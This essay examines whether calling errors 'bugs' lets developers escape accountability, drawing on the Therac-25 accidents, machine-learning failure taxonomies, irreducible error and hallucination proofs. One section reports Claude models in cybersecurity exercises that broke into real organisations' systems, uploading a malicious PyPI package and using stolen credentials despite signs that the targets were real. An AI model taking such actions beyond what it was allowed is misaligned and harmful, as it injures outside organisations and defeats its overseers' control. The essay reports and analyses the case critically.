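# Bugs as a barrier to accountability in machine learning systems

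## What did Nissenbaum mean by calling bugs a barrier to accountability?

A software bug is an error in a program or its design that makes a computer system do something its makers did not want. Programmers treat bugs as a normal part of their work because large programs nearly always contain some and testing finds only a portion of them. In a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that this attitude does moral harm. If everyone expects software to have errors, people can easily conclude that nobody has to answer for an error that injures somebody. Nissenbaum counted bugs among four "barriers to accountability". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extended the argument to machine learning, in which developers fit statistical models to data instead of writing out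 every rule.

### Answering, being at fault, and paying

Accountability here means being obliged to explain a harm, face judgement for it and possibly face sanctions. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for a harm. Either can exist without the other. For example, a firm's insurer can pay an injured customer without anyone explaining what went wrong, and an engineer can give a full and honest account of a mistake without owing anybody money.

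Accountability usually rests on blameworthiness, and Nissenbaum relied on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out his three conditions for fault. The act must have caused the harm. The act must have been faulty, meaning that it made harm unduly likely, whether on purpose or through negligence (a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm in that position would take). And the harm must be of the kind that the faulty act made likely. A cook who stores rat poison beside the flour is at fault, because somebody may eat it. If the tin instead falls off the shelf and breaks a colleague's toe, the third condition is not met, because the act was faulty for making poisoning likely, not broken toes.

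On Nissenbaum's view people are accountable when they step forward to answer for harms for which they are to blame. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, the worry was that with computers nobody would step forward, sometimes from honest puzzlement and sometimes from evasion. Each of the four barriers is a way for that to happen:

- Many hands: so many people and firms contribute to a system that it is hard to say whose act caused the harm.
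- Bugs: people accept software errors as inevitable and so do not count them as anyone's fault.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine and stop looking for a human being.
- Ownership without liability: software firms claim the full rights of an owner while their licences disclaim responsibility for what the product does.

### How the excuse works

Nissenbaum used "bug" broadly, for errors of modelling and design as well as of coding. Her argument begins with a point most programmers would grant, that errors are "endemic to programming". Because bugs then seem inherent to software, people come to see them as "natural hazards of any substantial system". People may pity the victims of a flood or build a higher wall, but they blame nobody for the flood. In the same way, the public comes to accept the harm bugs cause as a "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no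 one accountable".

Any large program will contain some errors, but it doesn't follow, as this argument assumes, that a particular error could not have been prevented. A hospital may know that a few patients will catch infections whatever it does, and still be at fault when a surgeon does not wash their hands.

Medicine has an agreed standard of care, the practices a competent professional is expected to follow, which separates negligent errors from unavoidable ones. Software lacked such a standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nissenbaum's main complaint was that without clear standards of negligence, people expect bugs and often excuse them. The same excuse then covers errors that any careful programmer would have caught and errors that nobody could have found.

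In Feinberg's terms, the excuse that bugs are inevitable is a claim that the faulty-act condition isn't met. Everyone may agree that the program caused the injury and still see no faulty act behind it. Cooper and colleagues point out that as debugging tools improve and norms change, an error once considered inevitable can come to be considered sloppy. Calling a bug "inevitable" therefore describes, at most, what programmers could do at the time.

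### The Therac-25

Nissenbaum's essay cites Leveson and Turner's (1993) *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which is still the best test of the argument. The inquiry reconstructed six massive overdoses that the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, gave to patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of the six patients died of the overdose or its complications. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25 and had installed eleven of the machines.

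The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable had to put the right equipment in the beam's path for each. In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the routine that set them checked for edits only at the start, so her correction had no effect on the beam. Another routine, running at the same time, did pick up the corrected letter and put the turntable in the electron position. The beam now had X-ray settings while the turntable was set for electrons, and the program apparently didn't check that the two matched.

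The patient was prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations estimated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed an underdose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she had learned to do when the machine paused, and the patient felt a second shock. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

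A different fault caused the last accident, at Yakima, Washington. Leveson and Turner explain that the program added one to a stored number on each pass through a setup routine, and any value except zero triggered a check on the position of the equipment in the beam's path. The number was stored in a single byte, which can't hold a value above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments. The patient, who should have received 86 rads in total, may have received 8,000 to 10,000. AECL repaired the fault by having the program store a fixed value instead of counting.

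These are bugs by any definition. But an earlier machine, the Therac-20, also contained the Tyler error and hurt no one. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that the Therac-20 there blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to practise on it. He traced this to the students' odd ways of editing the screen, and then to the same error. Leveson and Turner report that independent hardware circuits on the Therac-20 kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

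AECL decided not to carry over all of these circuits and mechanical interlocks to the Therac-25, and relied on software for much of their work. One person wrote that software over several years, with very little documentation. The company's 1983 safety analysis explicitly excluded any remaining programming errors, but it gave the event "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of four in a billion, with no justification.

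AECL's conduct after the reports came in is even harder to describe as a bug. After the first overdose, in Georgia, its engineers told the hospital's physicist that the failure he suspected was impossible. After the second, in Ontario, the company blamed a microswitch, though it could not reproduce the failure, and claimed that its modifications had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. After the first Yakima overdose, in December 1985, AECL assured the hospital in writing that no malfunction could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it knew about Ontario and the Georgia patient had already sued. It gave Tyler much the same answer in March and suggested an electrical fault. Tyler put the machine back into service on April 7, and a second patient there was overdosed four days later. The hospital's own physicist, Fritz Hager,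 then found the cause by practising the operator's keystrokes until he could type them fast enough to reproduce the failure.

Saying that a bug killed these patients identifies two coding errors but leaves out most of what went wrong. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, applies Nissenbaum's barriers to the accidents and lists careless programming, lack of testing and missing safety features among the problems that talk of bugs covered up. The denials belong on the list too, because they kept other hospitals from learning that their machine was dangerous. Leveson and Turner complain that most earlier accounts had blamed a software error "and stopped there".

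The Therac-25 case fits Nissenbaum's argument badly in one respect. For most of the period, AECL denied that the machine had overdosed anyone; it did not argue that bugs are inevitable. The people who settled for "software error" as the explanation were largely those who wrote about the accidents afterwards. The case is therefore better evidence of what that term leaves out than of a company using it as a defence.

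Leveson and Turner also accept the premise of the excuse, writing that "there is always another software bug." They conclude that nobody should design a machine in which a single software error can cause a catastrophe. The US Food and Drug Administration came to a similar view in February 1987, when it told AECL that software corrections were not enough and that the turntable needed a hardware interlock.

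This seems to me the most damaging reply to the excuse that bugs are inevitable, because it accepts that they are. A firm that knows some errors will survive testing has a reason to build protection against them. If it leaves the protection out, that omission is the faulty act, whatever one thinks of the error itself. Feinberg's third condition is also met, because missing interlocks make overdoses likely, and overdoses are what happened. Yet Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that engineers were still often replacing hardware backups with software in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants.

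### Nissenbaum's remedies

Nissenbaum proposed that people presume someone is answerable for a malfunction unless careful inquiry shows that it was "indeed, no one's fault", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from a 1994 version of the essay. The presumption allows for true accidents but changes who has to explain the malfunction. In the Therac-25 case, hospital staff had to prove that the machine was capable of an overdose. Under the presumption, AECL would have had to show, from the first burn onwards, that nothing it had done was to blame.

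A standard of care would provide the missing way to tell careless errors from unavoidable ones. By 1993 there was little dispute about some of what it should include. Leveson and Turner thought AECL had apparently violated basic principles, including documenting the software as it is written, keeping designs simple, building in a record of errors, and testing each module as well as the whole system. They were still wary of official standards, because a company may meet the standard and consider its moral duty done.

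The remaining proposal was strict liability, which does not require proof that anyone was at fault. Nissenbaum wanted it for defective consumer software and for software with a great impact on individuals or society. Because fault would not matter, claiming that a bug could not be helped would be no defence.

But strict liability secures compensation, which can take the place of an explanation of what went wrong. In one of the Therac-25 lawsuits, the lawyers tried to question the programmer under oath, but the parties settled first. None of the AECL employees who testified could say anything about his education or experience. This seems to support Nissenbaum's advice to keep accountability distinct from liability to compensate.

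### Two early replies

Gotterbarn (2001), in *Informatics and Professional Responsibility*, catalogued the ways software developers avoid responsibility, including through their choice of words. Programmers say they "find" bugs in a program. This wording directs attention to catching the bug and away from how it got there. "Programmer error" would be a plainer term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Gotterbarn, people who say "bug" or "computer error" are less inclined to see the errors as their own or to work out how to prevent the next one.

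This is consistent with all of Nissenbaum's argument and adds that nobody has to argue that bugs are natural hazards if the word "bug" already suggests it. But I doubt that the substitute term would help much by itself. Leveson and Turner remark that virtually every factor in an accident can count as human error, and that saying so explains little. In the Therac-25 case, "programmer error" would direct attention to one man, who left AECL in 1986, and would still hide the managers who did without the interlocks. Gotterbarn also saw this danger and objected to models of responsibility that look for a single person to punish.

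Shay David's reply is more fundamental, because it defends part of the excuse. David (2004), in *Opening the Sources of Accountability*, argued that "bug" covers two kinds of failure. In the first, the intended behaviour is clear but the program does not deliver it, as when it loops forever or mismanages its memory and crashes. In the second, the program does what its designers meant, but their model of the world was incomplete. David's example, borrowed from the computer scientist Brian Smith, is the American missile warning system that mistook radar reflections from the rising moon for a Soviet attack. Testing does little to catch this second kind of failure, because it compares the program with a specification based on the same incomplete model.

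David concluded that the two kinds of failure call for different kinds of accountability. Programmers should answer for errors of execution, which a careful reading of the code can usually reveal. Designers whose model fell short might be blameworthy by Feinberg's tests, but David would not hold them accountable in the same way, because engineers who had to foresee everything would never finish a working system.

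David rejected strict liability for the related reason that it would deter people from writing software for critical uses at all. David kept Nissenbaum's standard of care and added a remedy drawn from open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. David argued that many users running a program in their own circumstances will expose gaps in the model that no laboratory test would.

The distinction is useful, but David relies on it too heavily. The Tyler error was a failure of execution by David's definition, since everyone knew that the beam should match the screen, yet it appeared only when a practised operator typed quickly. Failures of the model are also common. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from omissions in the requirements and from conditions the designers mishandled, and coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are unusual. Lighter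 accountability for shortcomings of the model would therefore apply to most of the harm.

Some such shortcomings are beyond anyone's foresight, but moonrise is predictable. Whether the designers of a warning system should have thought of it is an ordinary question about negligence, and answering it requires the standard of care that David and Nissenbaum both wanted. Their disagreement over strict liability is harder to settle. David argues that under strict liability, firms would not have written some software and radiation machines would not have saved some patients, but grants that nobody can know how many such patients there were.

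## What counts as a bug in a machine learning system?

A conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote. A program that screens moles, for example, might contain the rule that any mole wider than six millimetres needs a doctor's attention. If the rule is wrong, a programmer can find the line and change it. Developers who use machine learning for the same task instead collect thousands of photographs that doctors have labelled as cancerous or harmless, choose a type of model, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. When the finished model misses a cancer, there may be no faulty line of code to find.

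The code around the model can still contain bugs like the Therac-25's, but Cooper and colleagues argue that the statistical method adds errors of its own. Any model misclassifies some cases, and because training involves random choices, two models trained on the same data can behave differently. Many experts would call these features of machine learning rather than bugs. In 1996, calling an error a bug may have been "a mere ploy to dodge blame", but today it is more plausible that some errors are inherent in the method. So although better debugging tools make more errors avoidable, new kinds of software introduce errors that nobody yet knows how to remove.

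A hospital that replaces a written rule with a learned model chooses to accept the model's errors. Even if nobody could have prevented a particular misclassification, somebody decided that a method that sometimes misclassifies was good enough for the job, and that person can be asked to justify the decision.

### Three kinds of error

Some models cause harm because the idea behind them is wrong. Developers may assume that a straight line will fit their data, or that a face can show whether someone is a criminal. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a system for recognising criminality and claimed that it worked "with no racial bias". *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an open letter in which critics replied that the only plausible link between appearance and "criminality" was bias in the category itself. If police arrest people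 of a certain appearance more often, for example, a model trained on arrest photographs will learn to recognise that appearance. The model can then beat chance in tests without revealing anything about who commits crimes.

Developers who never stated an assumption can blame the harm it causes on an inexplicable bug. The excuse is weak, because the mistake lies in a decision people made before training began. Such errors belong with the failures David traced to designers' incomplete model of the world, but this one was foreseeable.

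A model with sound premises will still get individual cases wrong. Developers are suspicious of a model that scores 100%, because it has probably memorised its training examples and will do badly on new ones. They can therefore tell anyone harmed by an error that some errors were inevitable. Nest Labs made a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could silence by waving at it. No sensor recognises a wave perfectly, and the company, which recalled the detector in 2014, found in testing that people could switch the alarm off by accident. Raji and colleagues accept that such misreadings are inevitable, but they class the case as a missing safety feature because the detector had no failsafe against them. Leveson and Turner had earlier taken the same view of the Therac-25's missing interlocks.

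Other models perform worse in use than in testing. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the software company Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers later found that its risk estimates were a poor fit for other hospitals. By calling such a shortfall a bug, developers can avoid saying whether it came from careless testing or from distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. Distribution shift is only a partial excuse, since a trial in the hospital that wants to use the model may reveal the shift. Raji and colleagues suspect that Epic's model was tested too little before release.

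Raji and colleagues took 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 out of a database of more than 800 incidents and classified them by what had gone wrong, whereas Cooper and colleagues had started from excuses.

| Kind of failure | What it includes | Example | Closest of the three kinds of error above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Tasks that no model could do, in principle or with any data that exist | Predicting crime without accurate records of where crimes occur | Faulty premises |
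| Engineering failures | Bad design, bad implementation, missing safety features | Idaho's formula for Medicaid assistance | Faulty premises in part; often plain carelessness |
| Post-deployment failures | Changed conditions, deliberate attacks, unplanned uses | Las Vegas police using unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches | Bad performance in use |
| Communication failures | False, exaggerated or misleading claims about a product | Amazon's marketing of facial recognition to police | None |

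The Idaho case shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge the excuse. When people with disabilities reported sudden cuts to their assistance, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked how the state calculated the amounts and was told that the method was a trade secret. A court ordered the state to disclose it. The disclosure showed that the formula's developers had discarded two-thirds of their records because of data entry errors and nonsensical entries, and had built the formula from the rest. Until then, nobody affected could have distinguished this from an unavoidable statistical error. This is a good argument for Nissenbaum's presumption that somebody is answerable.

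Communication failures matter because an error rate is a fair warning only if buyers hear about it. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition service and got 28 false matches with a database of mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But the ACLU had used the default setting, and Amazon's promotional material had used 80% or 85%. The advice to raise the threshold was in manuals that users did not read.

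The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted this taxonomy. The taxonomy cannot show what share of errors is avoidable, because it is based on failures that somebody thought worth reporting. An ordinary mistake by a sound model rarely makes the news, which may be why the taxonomy has no category for such mistakes.

### Two excuses for one missed cancer

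Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is 94% accurate in its developers' tests. If it is as accurate in the clinic, the developers can say they expected its mistakes, and if it is much less accurate, they can blame the difference on a bug.

A footnote describes how developers could "see-saw" between the two answers. Suppose a patient whose cancer the system missed demands an explanation. The developers point to the 94%. She replies that an average does not explain what happened to her, so they call her case a bug. When she asks who should have prevented the bug, they go back to the model as a whole and say it is working to specification because it is within its expected error.

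The two answers contradict each other, because a mistake that the specification allows for is not a defect. Someone with the power to question the developers further can make them choose. If they call the mistake a bug, they have to explain how it got past testing. If they say the system was working to specification, they have to explain who settled on 94% for a cancer test, and what they arranged for the patients it would fail. As Cooper and colleagues point out, people decided on that margin of error, though it may look like a fixed property of the system.

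They treat the appeal to specification as a way of making the computer a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the death but has no intentions. Someone who blames the computer names the wrong culprit, whereas someone who pleads that bugs are inevitable denies that there is one. By that test, saying "the model is performing as expected" seems closer to the plea about bugs, since the speaker blames neither a person nor a machine.

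Blaming the machine can also affect how much blame falls on others. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping scam that used a cloned voice. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, its user and the system itself, and 36% of them assigned some to the system. When the researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, participants moved its share to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the judgements that had blamed the system, depending on the method of calculation. However, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people who stressed the machine's part in a decision blamed its developers more.

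### Who has to answer, and to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain itself to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can demand an explanation before anyone has established fault.

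Cooper and colleagues draw four questions from this definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. If the developers of the cancer detector call a missed cancer a bug, all four become harder to answer.

Regulations, contracts and company rules usually determine who is responsible for a software error. But if everyone regards the error as a normal part of machine learning, there is little reason to name anyone as responsible. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what the developers should be responsible for. If a system misses a cancer, for example, the miss may be one of the errors the developers expected, the clinic's photographs may have differed from those used in training, or the developers may have started from a bad assumption.

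It is hard to say whether developers owe an explanation to an individual patient or to a whole group, because a system may do worse for everyone with dark skin while the evidence turns up one patient at a time. It is also unclear how far a model must depart from expectations before its developers have to explain themselves, because every model rests on simplifying assumptions and outsiders know few of them.

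Much of the problem is missing information, which a forum with the power to demand records could obtain. Accuracy figures for each skin type, for example, would show whether a group has grounds for complaint. But records can't establish who must answer for errors that were expected, because that requires a law, a contract or a professional rule.

### Fairness as a counterexample

Cooper and colleagues offer algorithmic fairness as evidence that the barrier can be weakened. Most computer scientists traced discrimination in models to biased or unbalanced data and developed training methods to correct for it. Because historical data contain so much bias, they could instead have called discriminatory models buggy, called discrimination inherent to learning from data, or agreed on some tolerable amount of it.

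This shows that a profession can refuse to accept an error as inevitable, even when its source is everywhere. It is weaker evidence about accountability, because correcting an error is different from answering for the harm it did. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technical work did not treat unfairness as a matter of accountability. Although researchers had accepted a duty to fix the problem, the paper also describes a company that used the mathematics of fairness as a defence. When critics found bias in the risk scores that Northpointe sold to courts, the company replied that no tool can satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness at once, and cited one by which its scores looked unbiased.

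Raji and colleagues add that fairness research often assumes that the uncorrected model works. Audits of hiring software, for instance, mostly check that it selects members of protected groups at a rate at least 80% of that for others. They rarely check whether it identifies good employees, so software that is useless for everyone can still pass.

### When the model acts

The 2022 paper is mainly about models that classify or predict. Companies now also use models as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four occasions when its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models were doing exercises that required them to attack a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation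 without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

The misconfiguration was an ordinary human error, and nothing about machine learning excuses it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributes it to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the runs in real time would have helped reveal it sooner.

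The models' conduct is harder to classify. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name.

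In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record with stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now called the conduct misaligned, meaning that the model did not behave as its developers intended. It found recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on.

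Of the three kinds of error, bad performance in use comes closest to this case, since Anthropic had never tested an exercise with such mixed signs of simulation and reality. But unlike the skin cancer system, which fails by doing its task badly, these models did harm by pursuing theirs too far. There was also no equivalent of the 94%, because nobody had told outsiders what rate of break-ins to expect.

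The argument that such errors are inevitable is also weak here. Anthropic found no single root cause in the training, but in a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In a separate test, adding more alignment training also reduced biased reasoning. The simulations may not predict behaviour in real systems, but they suggest that developers can make an error less likely without being able to explain it.

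Anthropic trained the models and shared responsibility for the exercises, so moving the failure from one category to the other changes little about who should answer for it. The category would matter a great deal if one company had built the model and an unrelated one had set up the test. In July Anthropic said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with "a blameless postmortem culture", which looks for causes without looking for individuals to punish. In Bovens's terms, the company gave an explanation but chose most of the questions itself. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has since agreed to investigate with wide access to records and staff. It can question Anthropic and publish a judgement, but it cannot impose penalties.

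### Does the word "bug" change whom people blame?

Anthropic changed the category, and several writers believe that such labels matter a great deal. A United Nations University commentary argues that "hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that a language model presents as fact, "lets developers and companies off the hook". Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* prefers "bullshit", arguing that a chatbot never tries to represent the world. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes a similar complaint about human-like descriptions of AI in policy.

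No published experiment seems to have tested whether calling an error a "bug", "glitch" or "hallucination" changes how much people blame the developers. The claim that it does therefore rests on argument, and experiments on related questions give it mixed support.

The largest recent test of human-like language about AI found that the wording made little or no difference to how people ranked responsibility for harms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people in the United States articles about AI. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked how responsible the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself were for various harms. Another 97 people read alarming articles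 about AI and became more pessimistic about its effect on society, so a single reading can change some opinions. But those articles did not shift the developers' ranking either, which may mean this measure is hard to move.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports a smaller experiment, in which 122 students read about a medical chatbot whose advice had killed someone. In one version, "Dr. A.I. made an error"; in the other, the chatbot was a tool that had generated a recommendation. On average, students rated the company's responsibility slightly higher in the first version (72.1 out of 100) than in the second (69.3), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A regression that accounted for the students' experience with AI did find the predicted effect, but a result that depends this much on the analysis is weak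 evidence.

Larger differences appear when experimenters change what people believe about the cause of an error. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) compared reactions to companies after errors by algorithms and by people. In one of its studies, participants who read about an investment firm's costly mistake rated the firm 4.55 on a scale from 0 to 7 if an algorithm had made the mistake and 3.63 if a person had, according to Texas McCombs' *Sorry, Siri*. They also held the firm less responsible for an algorithm's error.

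People also seem to keep more trust in a system after a mistake if it is described as self-learning. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, showed 286 people identical forecasts, including one bad mistake. Afterwards, those who thought the forecasts came from a self-learning "AI" rated their trust at 67 out of 100, against 57 for those who thought they came from a rule-based "algorithm". A second study, with 657 people, found a smaller gap of 67 to 63. Participants expected the rule-based system to repeat its mistake. The studies measured trust rather than blame, but the results fit the suggestion that people excuse errors more readily in machine learning than in ordinary software.

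The best support for the claim about wording comes from outside computing. Across studies with 3,081 participants, *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2025) found that softer names for bribery and fraud made the acts seem less serious and reduced people's wish to punish them. But bribery and fraud are deliberate, unlike most software errors. Researchers could test the claim directly by describing the same missed cancer to one group as a "bug" and to another as a "mistake by the developers", then asking both groups what the developers owe the patient.

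## Which machine learning errors are unavoidable, and whom does that excuse?

Suppose two patients have moles that look identical in photographs, and only one is cancerous. A detector that uses only the photographs must give both patients the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them. More training data or computing power would not help. Statisticians call this irreducible error, or Bayes error. It remains even for the best possible predictor, because the inputs do not determine the answer. This is the only part of a model's error that developers can rightly call inevitable.

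### How much error is irreducible?

Let x stand for everything the detector has to go on for a patient, and p(x) for the share of patients with that x who have cancer. The best possible detector answers "cancer" when p(x) is at least one half and "healthy" otherwise. Either way it is wrong about the smaller group, so its chance of error is whichever is smaller, p(x) or 1 − p(x). The irreducible error R* is the average of that chance over all patients:

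R* = E[min(p(X), 1 − p(X))]

*Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) gives this formula and notes that no classifier can have a lower error. For example, if 30 of every 100 patients with a certain kind of photograph have cancer, the best single answer for all 100 is "healthy", which is wrong for 30 of them.

This minimum depends on the inputs. A biopsy would separate most of those 30 patients from the other 70, which would lower the irreducible error. So whoever decided that the detector would use only photographs also set its minimum error. They may have had good reasons, such as cost, but they can be asked to explain them.

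Developers also rarely know the minimum error rate. They learn whether each patient had cancer, but never observe p(x). Researchers can estimate the minimum, and *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) compared such estimates with the error rates of the best classifiers on standard datasets. Noisy labels made the estimates unreliable until the researchers corrected for the noise. A developer who calls a 6% error rate unavoidable therefore needs evidence beyond the error rate itself.

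### Errors that people can reduce

*On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) sets out the standard division of the rest of a model's error into approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error comes from the choice of model. If the cancerous cases form a circle on a graph, no straight line will separate them from the harmless ones, however much data the developers collect. Estimation error is the gap between the trained model and the best model of the same type, and it usually shrinks with more data. Approximation error is hard to measure, so developers can't always tell which kind explains a model's poor performance, but they can try a more flexible model or more photographs and see whether the errors fall.

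Chance during training also affects how well a model performs. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only the order of the training examples made a tumour detector's performance surprisingly variable. They see blaming chance for a missed tumour as another way of scapegoating the computer.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) is stricter in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*. He argues that because computers are deterministic, developers can build any system, even one that needs randomness, so that they can repeat exactly what it did. He calls it malpractice not to do so where it matters. But repeating a training run does not make the model's answers right. Suppose seven out of ten runs produce a model that detects a certain patient's cancer and three produce one that misses it. Good records would show only that her hospital got one of the three. If the developers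 had compared several models before release, they would have noticed the disagreement and could have sent patients like her to a doctor.

This division of errors assumes that future patients resemble those in the training data, so it doesn't cover distribution shift. Nobody can rule out that a clinic will buy a new camera or start to see older patients. Kroll's answer is regular measurement, which most operators already do, if only to protect their investment. A shift may therefore excuse the first few errors after a change, but hardly errors that continue for a year.

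### The same accuracy with different victims

Even when nobody can lower an error rate, the rate doesn't determine who suffers the errors. Suppose a cancer detector is 94% accurate, like the one Cooper and colleagues imagine, and is used on 10,000 patients, 2,000 of whom have cancer. It makes 600 errors. Such a detector usually gives each patient a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a warning.

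| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 150 | 450 |
| False alarms | 450 | 150 |
| Total errors | 600 | 600 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Share of cancers found | 92.5% | 77.5% |

Raising the threshold spares 300 healthy people a false alarm but leaves 300 people with cancer untreated. Accuracy is the same at both thresholds, so it can't justify choosing one over the other.

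The formula for irreducible error also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which is why the best detector by that measure flags only patients whose chance of cancer is above 50%. If a hospital thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should warn every patient whose chance is above 10%. It would then make more errors in total but do less harm. It could avoid missing any cancers by sending everyone for a biopsy. Irreducible error is the minimum for all errors combined, so developers can't cite it as a minimum for missed cancers.

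Accuracy also depends on how common the disease is. If only 5% of the patients had cancer, a program that labeled every patient healthy would be 95% accurate. It would be more accurate than the detector even though it missed all 500 cancers.

### Do language models have to hallucinate?

A mathematical proof supports the claim that errors are unavoidable in language models, but the result is narrower than people often suppose. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies models after pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

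The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from a rule. If many facts of this kind appear exactly once in the training data, there are probably many more that do not appear at all. A calibrated model has to give statements of this unseen kind about as much probability as they have in real text. But it cannot tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so most of those it produces are false. With a probability of at least 99%, and assuming that no unseen fact is much likelier than the rest,

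hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − two correction terms

The corrections are small when the training set is large and false statements far outnumber true ones. If half of all posts about lunch appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent roughly half of its statements about lunch.

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times in the training data. Titles of books and articles usually do appear many times, because publishers, libraries and other authors repeat them. They mention one of the best-known harms from hallucination, in which lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases. Later judgments and textbooks repeat the names of real cases too,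 so the statistical bound on hallucination probably doesn't excuse that model's developers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They considered using a language model to sort valid statements from errors, and showed that its rate of false output is at least about twice its sorting error rate. When facts follow no pattern, the model cannot reliably sort true statements from false ones. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

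However, they argue that hallucination is inevitable "only for base models", which have only been pretrained. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list, used a calculator for sums and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would not be calibrated, but developers give up some calibration anyway when they train a model further to make it useful.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. But they define hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the correct answer, which would seem to include answering "I don't know". The proof is therefore a poor defence for confident false answers.

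Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still guess because of how they are tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess can gain a point but can't lose one, so a model trained to score well learns to guess. When they asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

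Their remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer with each question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one earns one and "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. At 80%, a guess loses one point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9).

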